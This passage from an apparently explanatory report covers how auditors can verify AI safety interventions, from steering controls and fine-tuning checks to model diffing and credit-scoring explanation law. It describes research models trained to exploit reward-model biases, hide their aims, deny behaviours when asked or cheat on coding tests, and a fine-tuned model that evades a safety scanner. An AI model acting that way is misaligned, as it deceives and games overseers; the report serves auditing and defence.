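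| Control | Supports the mechanism | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state reference | Whole state 2.0, weapons direction 1.7 | Whole state 0.1, weapons direction 1.7 |
| Random directions of equal size | 50 directions, all between −0.2 and 0.2 | Several reach 1.5 |
| Dose and response | An effect at natural size that grows steadily | No effect until 20 times the natural size |
| Removal as well as addition | Adding brings in weapons content and removing takes it out | Adding works, but removing changes nothing |
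| Untouched inputs | Answers about benches stay the same | Answers about benches also get worse |

One random direction isn't enough to compare with the developer's direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points when applied at two different strengths, so even a meaningless direction can have an effect. The meaningful direction still had a much larger effect in that experiment. With several dozen random directions, the auditor can see how unusual the developer's result is.

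Directions of equal size may also disturb the model by different amounts. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) therefore compared the real directions with three kinds of control across four models and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy: random directions of equal size, directions built from shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed unrelated output as much as the real ones did. The real directions clearly outperformed all three. Shuffled labels are worth the extra work because in *PRISM* they revealed a problem that random directions did not.

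Raj measured dose and response at nine strengths from −2 to 2, and also expressed each strength as a share of the typical activation size. An auditor can use that share to judge whether the model could plausibly reach such a state by itself. A smooth dose-response curve is only moderate evidence that the effect comes through the named concept, because a dormant pathway can also respond smoothly.

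Removing the concept should count most as evidence, because it is closest to what a suppression filter does. Adding the concept shows only that the direction can produce talk of weapons. If removing the concept changes nothing, the model probably has another route to the same answer, or a backup component that becomes active when the usual one fails. In either case, the developer can't say that suppression made the model safer. The auditor should test removal both by setting the concept to zero and by setting it to its level in harmless requests, since zero may be an unusual state.

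Untouched inputs are requests without the concept. Suppression has almost nothing to remove from them, so it should change almost nothing. The auditor should choose these inputs after the developer has fixed the layer and strength. Raj selected settings that appeared to lower scores on three standard tests by no more than 1 percentage point. On fresh questions, only 37.5% of those settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a 3-point limit, 72.7% did. Some settings that passed still damaged abilities that the three tests didn't measure.

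If an intervention passes all five controls, the auditor can reasonably conclude that, for prompts like those tested, information about weapons passes through this layer largely along the named direction, and that suppression works at least partly by removing that information. The model may also have other routes, which a differently worded request might use, and the conclusion applies only to the version of the model tested.

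An auditor could adapt the edited states in Shih and colleagues' first experiment into a more demanding test. The auditor would replace the internal state for "bomb" with the one for "firework", then ask follow-up questions about storage, cost and permits. If the model is computing from the firework concept, its answers should all fit a firework. If they only become vaguer, the edit has probably just damaged the model.

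An intervention that fails these controls may still reduce harmful answers by as much as the developer measured. The developer would then have to report the effect without claiming to know the mechanism, as most developers already do with fine-tuning.

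## What can be verified about a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning gives an auditor no labelled direction to test. The auditor can still check the model's behaviour, and can learn a good deal about what the training did from the training examples, the recipe, the logs and the weights before and after fine-tuning.

### Checking the recipe and repeating the run

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) published the kind of training record an auditor would want. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to misbehave in specific ways so that others could practise identifying the misbehaviour. They trained one version on 6,000 conversations, once each, in batches of 8, which takes 750 steps. If the log recorded 900 steps, training would have used 7,200 conversations, and the developer would have to explain the extra 1,200.

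An auditor can check a developer's account of fine-tuning by repeating the training run, which is harder to fake than a log. The auditor trains the weights from before fine-tuning, using the data and recipe the developer supplied, and compares the result with the model in use. The weights will rarely match exactly, because small rounding differences build up during training, so the auditor should repeat the run several times. If the developer's model differs from the repeats by more than they differ from each other, the developer probably withheld some of the data or used a different recipe. This test could still miss small omissions, which can matter because ten training examples can be enough to undo a model's safeguards.

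An auditor can also test which examples caused a change by repeating the training without them. Suppose harmful answers about weapons fall from 50% to 10% after training on all the data, but only to 45% when the auditor leaves out the weapons examples. Those examples account for most of the fall. This is causal evidence about the data, but it doesn't explain what changed inside the model. Retraining is practical for a few thousand examples, but much less so for a long run of reinforcement learning on a large model.

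### What an auditor can learn from the training data

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how much the data help. They had an AI agent judge whether someone had fine-tuned an OpenAI model for harmful purposes. The agent audited eight harmful fine-tunes, built from data that passed content filters, and five benign ones. It audited each model 20 times and gave a risk score from 0 to 10 each time. The table gives the share of audits of harmful models that the agent flagged when it wrongly flagged at most 1% of audits of benign models.

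| What the agent could use | Harmful audits flagged |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models from before and after | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful prompts | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The same, plus harmful prompts adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The training data helped most when the agent used them to design a test. Some of the models misbehaved only when a prompt had a particular feature. A standard test lacked that feature, but the agent could find it in the training examples.

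However, the best result depends heavily on a single audit, because there were only 100 benign audits and the allowed false-alarm rate was 1%. With no false alarms allowed, detection with all tools drops from 56.2% to 6.2%, while the simpler combination in the row above still reaches 45.3%. Some of the high scores for benign models were also partly justified, because harmless training data had slightly weakened the model's refusals, which an auditor checking a safety claim would want to know.

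### Comparing activations before and after

Researchers call comparing a model with its earlier version "model diffing". In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (October 2025) showed that a simple comparison can reveal a lot. They ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts, subtracted the old activations from the new ones at the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. If the activations shift by (0.5, 0.2) on one text and by (0.3, −0.2) on another, the average shift is (0.4, 0). The part that depends on the text cancels, and the part common to both remains.

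They then translated the average shift into words and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", even though the web texts had nothing to do with baking.

The experiment covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent that saw the activation results and could ask both versions of a model five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. However, the "broad aim" was often just the topic. The agent with the activation results got most of the details right for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

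Minder and colleagues warn that such narrowly trained models may not realistically represent ordinary ones. The traces seem to come from overfitting, because every training example shares a theme and the model learns to expect that theme everywhere. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for naming the topic. General chat training left little or no trace. The method might expose a quick patch trained only on weapons refusals, but an auditor can't rely on it to detect safety training that developers mix with a lot of other data.

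Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get further with less access. They compare only the logits:

change = logit after fine-tuning − logit before

One method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning at each of 30 positions in 1,000 web texts, then counts which tokens appear most often. It found more relevant words than the activation method at every tested mixture of ordinary and fine-tuning text, up to a ratio of two to one.

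Other methods look for changed concepts. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on both versions of a model at once. In ten test models, they isolated directions that caused the fine-tuned behaviour, which an auditor could test much as they would a concept named by the developer. But a new direction may reflect the new data instead of a change in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, describes a control in which researchers also train the autoencoder on the old model with the new data and on the new model with the old data. The directions likely to come from the fine-tuning are those that appear only when the new model and new data are combined.

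Auditors may not need tools such as sparse autoencoders to describe how a model's behaviour changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that using a language model to compare the two versions' answers works about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. Pope and colleagues search for side effects in a similar way.

### A game with four teams and a hidden objective

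In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether people could work out what a fine-tuned model had learned (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). One group taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, the AI models that score answers during reinforcement learning, have 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. All the biases were fictional. The group trained Haiku to exploit 47 of them and to conceal its reasons. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general objective of getting high scores.

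Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. Three found the objective, and the key step was finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed. This suggests that access to the training data matters, but there were only four teams, and Anthropic points out that real training data may contain no small subset that explains everything.

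The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder and needed one researcher and 90 minutes. But searching the training data by meaning, with the same prompt, found the documents about biases just as well, so this was not a clear success for interpretability. The autoencoder was more useful for explaining why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. A search with the recipe returned other recipes, while the autoencoder entries active in the model included some about reward-model biases. The researchers switched those entries on and off and found that they were responsible for the chocolate. So auditors can sometimes get evidence of mechanism for a fine-tuned model too, although the entries' labels and effects would need the same checks as a developer's weapons direction.

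Kocher and colleagues later applied their logit comparison to an open copy of this model and found words related to at least a third of the 52 biases. They matched the words to a list of the biases, which an auditor wouldn't have. "Chocolate" would be a good lead, but "iron", "copper" and "atomic" are less obvious clues to a bias towards giving the atomic number of every element mentioned.

### AuditBench

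AuditBench allows a much larger test. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways. Because many models admitted their behaviour when asked, they also used two ways of training them not to. They report that models taught from documents about their behaviour admitted it on about 51% of test prompts before this additional training, and on about 2% after the stronger version of it.

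An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools had a second AI model write many varied prompts, for example by starting a document for the target model to continue. Three tools of this kind reached 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% without access to the target model's internals.

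Internal tools helped mainly on easier targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. In the hardest group, models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

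Part of the problem was how the agent used the tools. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder highlighted an entry about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. An experienced human might have done better with the same evidence, so the results don't show that internal tools are useless.

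AuditBench also tests less than a full audit would. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, so the scores don't show how often the agent would report one in a model without any. None of the 13 sets of tools included the training data or the model from before fine-tuning, the two resources that helped most in the other experiments.

The best score has risen a little since then. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of added weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. With this adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next best tool in their comparison and 44% for the best internal one. But a model with the adapter often reports behaviours it doesn't have. On the open copy of Anthropic's model, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 biases and never the objective behind them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026),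 in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, also used the training data and detected all seven behaviours they had planted. In one case the model had become broadly misaligned, which nobody could have predicted from the data alone. Their method roughly halves the rate of invented behaviours, but an auditor should still treat such self-reports as leads to test.

### A scanner for altered safety training

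A developer may also claim that a model's safety training is still intact, for instance after a customer has adapted the model. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, presents a scanner from Google that checks this in under a minute. It uses 16 pairs of similar requests, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse, and finds the difference-of-means direction between the harmful and the harmless ones. It then calculates how far apart the two groups are along that direction:

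separation = (average for harmful − average for harmless) / standard deviation within the groups

If the averages are 6 and 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the separation is 4. The scanner repeats this calculation for two other safety concepts, and a model passes if all three separations are above 3.5.

Messenger tested the scanner on 14 models. Two that had never had safety training scored below 0.7 on harmful content, while six of the seven with ordinary instruction training scored above 4.5. Messenger also classified each model using thresholds set on the other 13, and the scanner was right for 10 of the 14, or 71%. Individual scores are imprecise, with a typical 95% interval about 3.4 wide, nearly as large as the pass mark.

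A pass is also weak evidence about behaviour. Across the 14 models, separation correlated at −0.546 with the share of harmful requests the model complied with, so it accounts for only about 30% of the variation. The standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed comfortably with a score of 5.67 but still complied with 57% of the requests, by a rough count based on refusal phrases.

The most important failure involved a version of the same Llama model that someone had fine-tuned to stop refusing. It complied with 97% of the requests, yet its separation was 5.45 and its refusal direction was essentially unchanged. Messenger found no sign of the change in any layer checked, from 20% to 90% of the model's depth. The model apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer acted on the difference. Messenger suspects that the training changed only how the model turns its internal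 state into words, but has not verified this.

If a model passes the first test, the scanner can also compare its direction with the original model's, requiring a cosine similarity above 0.8. Messenger reports that this caught an altered Gemma model that complied with every request. However, the similarity fell below 0.8 only at some layers, and at the layer the scanner would normally choose it was 0.83, which passes. A changed signature is a good reason to investigate a model, but passing this check is weak evidence that the model's safety training still works.

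### Suppressing an ability or removing it

Research on fine-tuning helps explain how a model can keep its internal distinctions while its behaviour changes. An early study, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023), used artificial tasks on which the model's abilities were easy to trace. Fine-tuning rarely altered those abilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that made them seem to have changed, and a few steps of further training brought them back.

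A year later, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied three safety training methods, mostly on an artificial language, with supporting experiments on Llama models of 7 and 8 billion weights. Each method made small weight changes that pushed unsafe inputs towards the "null space" of a layer, which is the set of activations that the layer turns into zero. For example, a layer that subtracts the second number from the first turns (3, 3) into 0, so nothing about that input gets through. The changes barely affected safe inputs. Harmful requests that got around the training had activations resembling those of safe requests, so the changes didn't push them towards the null space.

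*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes experiments that deleted selected weights to find the ones a model needs for harmful answers. Safety training had made these weights more compact and easier to separate from those behind useful abilities, so the training changes more than surface behaviour. But refusals were still easy to break. After the deletions, models could lose the ability to produce harmful content and still recognise and explain it, which suggests that an ability can in principle be removed.

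An auditor should therefore distinguish between "the model refuses to explain how to build a bomb" and "the model can no longer explain it". Ordinary safety fine-tuning supports the first claim. A developer who claims that the model has lost the ability needs separate evidence, because these studies suggest that the ability usually remains after fine-tuning.

### Where a concept-level intervention has an advantage

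An auditor can verify presence more easily for fine-tuning than for a concept-level intervention, and can also repeat the training run to confirm where the change came from. Tests of effect work equally well for both. A fine-tuned model's training data also help somewhat with checking specificity, since they suggest which side effects to look for. None of these records establishes persistence.

The mechanism of a concept-level intervention is easier to verify than that of fine-tuning, because the developer has made a testable prediction about it. An auditor of a fine-tuned model can show which examples caused the new behaviour, but has to search for an internal explanation and may find one that only looks plausible. Concept-level interventions lose this advantage if the developer keeps the direction secret or if the direction fails the controls for label and effect.

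Being able to switch the intervention off is less of an advantage over models fine-tuned with LoRA, because developers often store the added weights separately and an auditor can leave those out just as easily.

Concept filters also make it easier to audit a single answer. When a filter blocks a reply, an auditor can see how much of the weapons concept the request contained and how much the filter removed. With a fine-tuned model, the auditor can send the same request to the model from before the training and see that the training changed the answer, but can't see what in the request led to the refusal.

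## How credit scoring tests the reasons given for a single decision

A US bank that refuses someone a loan must tell them why, whatever model it uses. This duty to explain a single decision makes lending the closest precedent for a developer who explains a blocked chatbot reply by naming a concept. Guidance such as SR 26-2 deals with whether a model is sound overall, but a refused applicant needs to know what counted against them. Researchers have tested credit explanations on real applicants' records, which gives some evidence of how reliable such explanations are.

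### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the regulation and its official interpretation. A lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing internal standards or saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score isn't enough.

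The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons a lender gives to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its link to repayment is unclear, as with the age of a car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. If an application passes an automatic score but fails a later review by a loan officer, the reasons must come from the review.

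The CFPB also publishes sample refusal letters with a checklist of common reasons. Under its *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a lender can't just tick the closest reason if it used a different factor. A lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The CFPB applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it wrote that lenders must give reasons even when they use models they don't fully understand. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), gives the example of an algorithm that rejects someone because of their profession. The lender probably couldn't give "insufficient projected income" as the reason, even if it treats the profession as a sign of future earnings.

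The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, because the circulars were statements of policy and never imposed duties of their own. The withdrawal did remove the explicit official confirmation that a model's complexity doesn't excuse lenders from this requirement.

Regulation B changed in 2026, but apparently not in its rules on giving reasons, which were still in the official interpretation in August. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in force since 21 July, amends the provisions on discouraging applicants, special credit programmes and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. The CFPB will no longer use disparate impact to enforce the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed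 Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations challenged the changes in court in October.

A lender can accurately state why it refused an applicant even when the reason is unfair. In November the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the advocacy group Better Markets complained that the OCC's new AI framework for bank examiners does not address the fair-lending risks of unexplained refusals.

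From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

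### Explanation rights in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, which produced scores but left the lending decisions to banks. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company that supplies a score may therefore have to provide this information even when someone else makes the final decision.

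The court's Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of 27 February 2025 concerned a mobile operator that had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the court required a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer could understand which of her data the company had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor an account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell someone how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

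The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this right from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, including the rules on which systems are high-risk, until as late as December 2027. Such a delay could leave the right with little practical effect until then. Separately, a revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, entitles borrowers to an explanation of an automated credit assessment and to human review.

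### Two exact calculations with different main reasons

Even an exact explanation depends on a choice of comparison. Suppose a lender calculates

score = 600 − 0.5 × utilisation − 20 × inquiries

Utilisation is the percentage of available credit that an applicant is using, and inquiries are recent applications for credit. An applicant with 80% utilisation and 2 inquiries scores 600 − 40 − 40 = 520. The pass mark is 550, so the lender refuses the application.

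The lender has to compare the applicant with somebody to find the main reason for its decision. The table shows how many points the applicant loses on each factor in four such comparisons.

| Comparison | Utilisation, inquiries | Points lost on utilisation | Points lost on inquiries | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average approved applicant | 30%, 1 | 25 | 20 | Utilisation |
| Top applicant | 10%, 0 | 35 | 40 | Inquiries |
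| Average of all applicants | 40%, 1.2 | 20 | 16 | Utilisation |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 60%, 1 | 10 | 20 | Inquiries |

In every row, the point differences add up exactly to the gap in score. The average approved applicant scores 565, which is 45 points more than this applicant, and 25 + 20 = 45. The top applicant scores 595, which is 75 points more, and 35 + 40 = 75.

The last two rows use the comparisons that the CFPB names as acceptable in its official interpretation. The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. Two lenders using the same formula could therefore rank the reasons differently for the same applicant and both follow the rule.

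With only two factors, the applicant would probably learn about both. But if a model had hundreds of factors and the letter had room for only four reasons, changing the comparison could remove a reason from the letter. The ranking also doesn't show what the applicant should do next. This applicant needs 30 more points, which would mean cutting utilisation from 80% to 20% or waiting until both inquiries no longer count.

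### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

Complex models don't have a formula that anyone can read in this way, so lenders use separate tools to estimate which factors mattered. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology, to test such tools. They note that the CFPB told lenders in its 2022 circular to validate these methods but didn't specify how.

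Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Six worked on explaining refusals, and the researchers added four open-source versions. The data came from a national credit bureau and covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. The models had to predict serious payment trouble within two years, which affected about 15% of those with a known outcome.

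The researchers built four models. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors much like the formula above, and a small neural network used 44 factors each. A larger neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, used all 652. The companies received the records of 3,000 people whose chance of default XGBoost estimated at more than 10%, the study's threshold for refusal. For each person, they had to name the four factors that led to the refusal.

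Most of the tools used LIME or SHAP. LIME alters an applicant's data slightly, measures how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP estimates how much each factor contributes, averaged over different combinations of the other factors. The best tools chose the four factors that, by SHAP's estimate, raised the predicted risk most. Others chose the factors with the largest contributions in either direction, which can give an applicant a "reason" that counted in their favour.

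#### Fidelity

Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and Spiess tested fidelity in two indirect ways. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named factors. If the model accepted that neighbour, something other than those four factors must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they improved the four factors and measured how much the predicted risk of default fell. They repeated both tests with four randomly chosen factors.

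| How the tools chose the factors | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Change in predicted risk, complex models | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Change in predicted risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, the best SHAP tools clearly identified relevant factors. They also did better than a harder control, in which the researchers changed the factors most closely correlated with those the tools named. LIME did little better than chance in the neighbour test, and changing the factors it named made the average applicant look slightly riskier.

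LIME did much better on the logistic regression, where changing the factors it identified lowered the predicted risk even more than changing those SHAP identified. Blattner and Spiess suggest this may be because LIME relies on straight-line approximations. An explanation method that works on a simple model may therefore fail on a complex one, so a developer who validates a method on a small test model hasn't shown that it works on the product.

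These figures can't be interpreted without the random control. Even when the four factors were random, the complex models rejected two-thirds of the neighbours. Without the control, a vendor could have made LIME's result sound respectable by reporting that 72% of similar applicants were also refused. Randomisation checks on image explanations serve a similar purpose.

Four factors also leave out much of what led to a refusal. On the complex models, improving the factors named by the best SHAP tools brought only 13% of refused applicants below the threshold, compared with 2% for random factors. This is partly because some applicants were far above the threshold and partly because each factor has a small effect in a model with 652 of them.

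#### Consistency

Blattner and Spiess also compared pairs of tools on the same applicant and model, counting how many of their four reasons matched. The best SHAP tools shared 2.4 reasons on average for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models. The LIME tools shared 1.1 and 0.3, respectively.

Some of this disagreement is superficial. One tool might name payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, and a lender would probably describe both as late payments. After the researchers sorted the factors into 14 broader groups, the best SHAP tools agreed on 2.3 of the four reasons for the complex models.

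Agreement between tools means less when reasons are sorted into broad groups, because broad groups make agreement easier. With only four groups, such as "mortgage" and "credit card", the reported average for all pairs of tools on the complex models was 3.5 shared reasons out of four. That figure can't be right if every pair counts equally. The averages reported for pairs of SHAP tools and pairs of LIME tools were lower, so mixed pairs would have to average about 4.3 shared reasons, which is impossible when there are only four.

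The same method also often gave different reasons for different models. The reasons from the best SHAP tools overlapped by only 30% between XGBoost and the larger neural network, although the two models had the same training data and similar accuracy. Different models can rely on different patterns, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but it means a lender can't reuse an old model's reasons for a new one.

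#### Usability

In a separate task, the companies had to suggest changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. US law doesn't require such suggestions, but many applicants want them.

| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants the changes would get accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% |

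One tool got 98% of applicants accepted by the XGBoost model, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per person. Another got everyone accepted by the logistic regression model with four changes each, but 52% of its changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. Depending on the model, between 25% and 37% of applicants received a plan that had nothing in common with the reasons the same company had given for rejecting them. A tool that is good at explaining a decision may be bad at advising someone how to change it, and vice versa.

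#### What the study leaves open

The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some factors, so they couldn't test the last step, in which a lender turns technical factors into the wording of a letter. An applicant could still get a misleading letter even if a tool identified the right factors. The study's models had also been tested and revised much less than a lender's own. Because the true reasons were unknown, the study shows that some tools beat others and beat chance, but not that they found the most important causes.

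Even so, the approach is useful to auditors because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers in advance. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the project, makes the same point and adds that no single tool was best for every regulatory task. The results for individual companies are anonymous, so a lender can't use them to choose a product.

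SmarterArticles describes three later papers, all from 2026, that are more pessimistic. A systematic review found that academic work meant to connect the law with explanation methods mostly fails to do so. A legal scholar in Poland called technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany showed mathematically that applicants can't use the most popular methods to find out whether a decision was wrong.

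The German result is compatible with the Stanford one. Suppose the credit bureau in the scoring example had recorded 80% utilisation when the true figure was 8%. The correct score would be 600 − 4 − 40 = 556, which is a pass. The explanation would still describe exactly how the lender reached 520, without revealing the mistake. But if the letter listed utilisation, the applicant would at least know which record to check.

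### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. She reasoned that an explanation matching a model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is right for 90% of applicants, the other 10% get a false account of the decision, and applicants can't tell which group they are in. She also disputed the common belief that black-box models are more accurate, at least for data such as credit records, where each column has a clear meaning.

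The Stanford figures seem to contradict her on accuracy. Given one person who defaulted and one who didn't, XGBoost ranked the defaulter as riskier 87.1% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the logistic regression. That difference could be worth a lot of money to a large lender. But Blattner and Spiess weren't trying to build the best possible interpretable model. One company submitted a model with only 20 factors, designed to be easier to interpret. The study doesn't report that model's score, but the six company models ranged from 84.4% to 87.1%, so it must have closed at least about 47% of the gap between the logistic regression and XGBoost.

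Another reply is that the main reason for a decision can depend on the comparison even when the model is fully interpretable, as it did with the scoring formula above. Rudin's approach has the considerable advantage of removing doubt about the calculation, but a lender would still have to state and defend its choice of comparison.

Her advice seems sound for credit scoring wherever a readable model performs nearly as well as the best black box. An auditor can then check a reason with a calculator and needs no separate evidence that an explanation tool works. Her argument is harder to apply to chatbots, because a word in a prompt doesn't have a fixed meaning the way a column in a credit record does. Even in Steerling-8B, the only step an auditor can check with a calculator is the last one, from the concept layer to the output.

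### Explaining one chatbot answer

Suppose a chatbot refuses a request and the developer says the weapons concept caused it to refuse. An auditor could start with the CFPB's standard for accurate reasons, which would require the concept to be a factor the system used, not just one that was active at the time. The auditor could also use the rule about two-stage decisions. If a separate filter blocked the reply after the model wrote it, the reason has to come from the filter, whatever concepts were active in the model.

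As in credit scoring, the main reason for a decision depends on the comparison used, even where the arithmetic is exact. Suppose a model like Steerling-8B refuses a request about explosives. The weapons concept has a score of 0.6 and adds 5 points per unit to the logit of "cannot", the first distinctive word of the refusal. The chemistry concept has a score of 0.9 and adds 3 points per unit. Compared with a request where both concepts score zero, weapons contributes 3.0 and chemistry 2.7, so weapons is the main reason. Compared with a question about the history of weapons, where weapons scores 0.6 and chemistry 0.1, weapons contributes nothing and chemistry contributes 2.4, so chemistry is the main reason. The developer should therefore name the comparison along with the concept. Requests that the model only just answers would be a sensible choice, since they correspond to credit applicants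 who just passed.

An auditor could adapt the Stanford tests too. For a few hundred refusals, they would find other requests with similar scores on the named concepts and count how many the chatbot answered. They would then lower those concepts to their usual level in answered requests and count how many refusals disappeared. Both tests need random concepts as a control, and the second also needs closely related ones, such as "explosions" for "weapons". If the explanation names only four concepts, the auditor should check how much of the effect those four account for, because Steerling-8B can use up to 160 for each token.

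With a fine-tuned model, the auditor has no concepts to test but can change the request, much as LIME changes an applicant's data. If the model refuses a question about a pipe bomb but answers the same question about a pipe organ, the word "bomb" mattered. This shows which part of the request led to the refusal, though not what happened inside the model. The test also works on a model with a concept filter and is a useful check on the developer's explanation.

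Other features of lending have no equivalent in a chatbot. Utilisation has a definition, and applicants can check the lender's figure against their own bank statements. No outside record shows that a request's weapons score should have been 0.6, so the concept's label needs its own evidence before it can serve as a reason. A credit decision also depends on one number and one threshold, whereas a chatbot's answer may contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own logits, and the same request may get a different answer the next time. An exact explanation of why the chatbot produced the word "cannot" therefore doesn't fully explain the answer, or why the weapons concept was active.

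Explanations can also serve a different purpose in AI safety than in lending. A lender that tells people how to qualify is helping them, provided that the changes they make leave them more likely to repay. If a developer told users which small changes would get a request about explosives past the filter, it would be telling them how to defeat the safeguard. The developer can reasonably withhold those details from users, but an auditor needs them because they show how easily the intervention fails.

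## Testing whether the intervention survives pressure on the model

Persistence is the last of the five assertions. To check that an effect lasts over time, the auditor mostly repeats earlier tests after each change to the model. The auditor also needs a different kind of test, one that puts pressure on the model itself, to check that the effect holds when people try to get around the intervention.

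### Observing a model and perturbing it

An auditor can observe a model by sending prompts and reading the answers, or perturb it by slightly changing its activations or weights and reading the answers again. Here the auditor perturbs the model to find out how large a change it takes to turn a refusal into a harmful answer. The patching experiments also changed activations, but to find out why a behaviour occurs.

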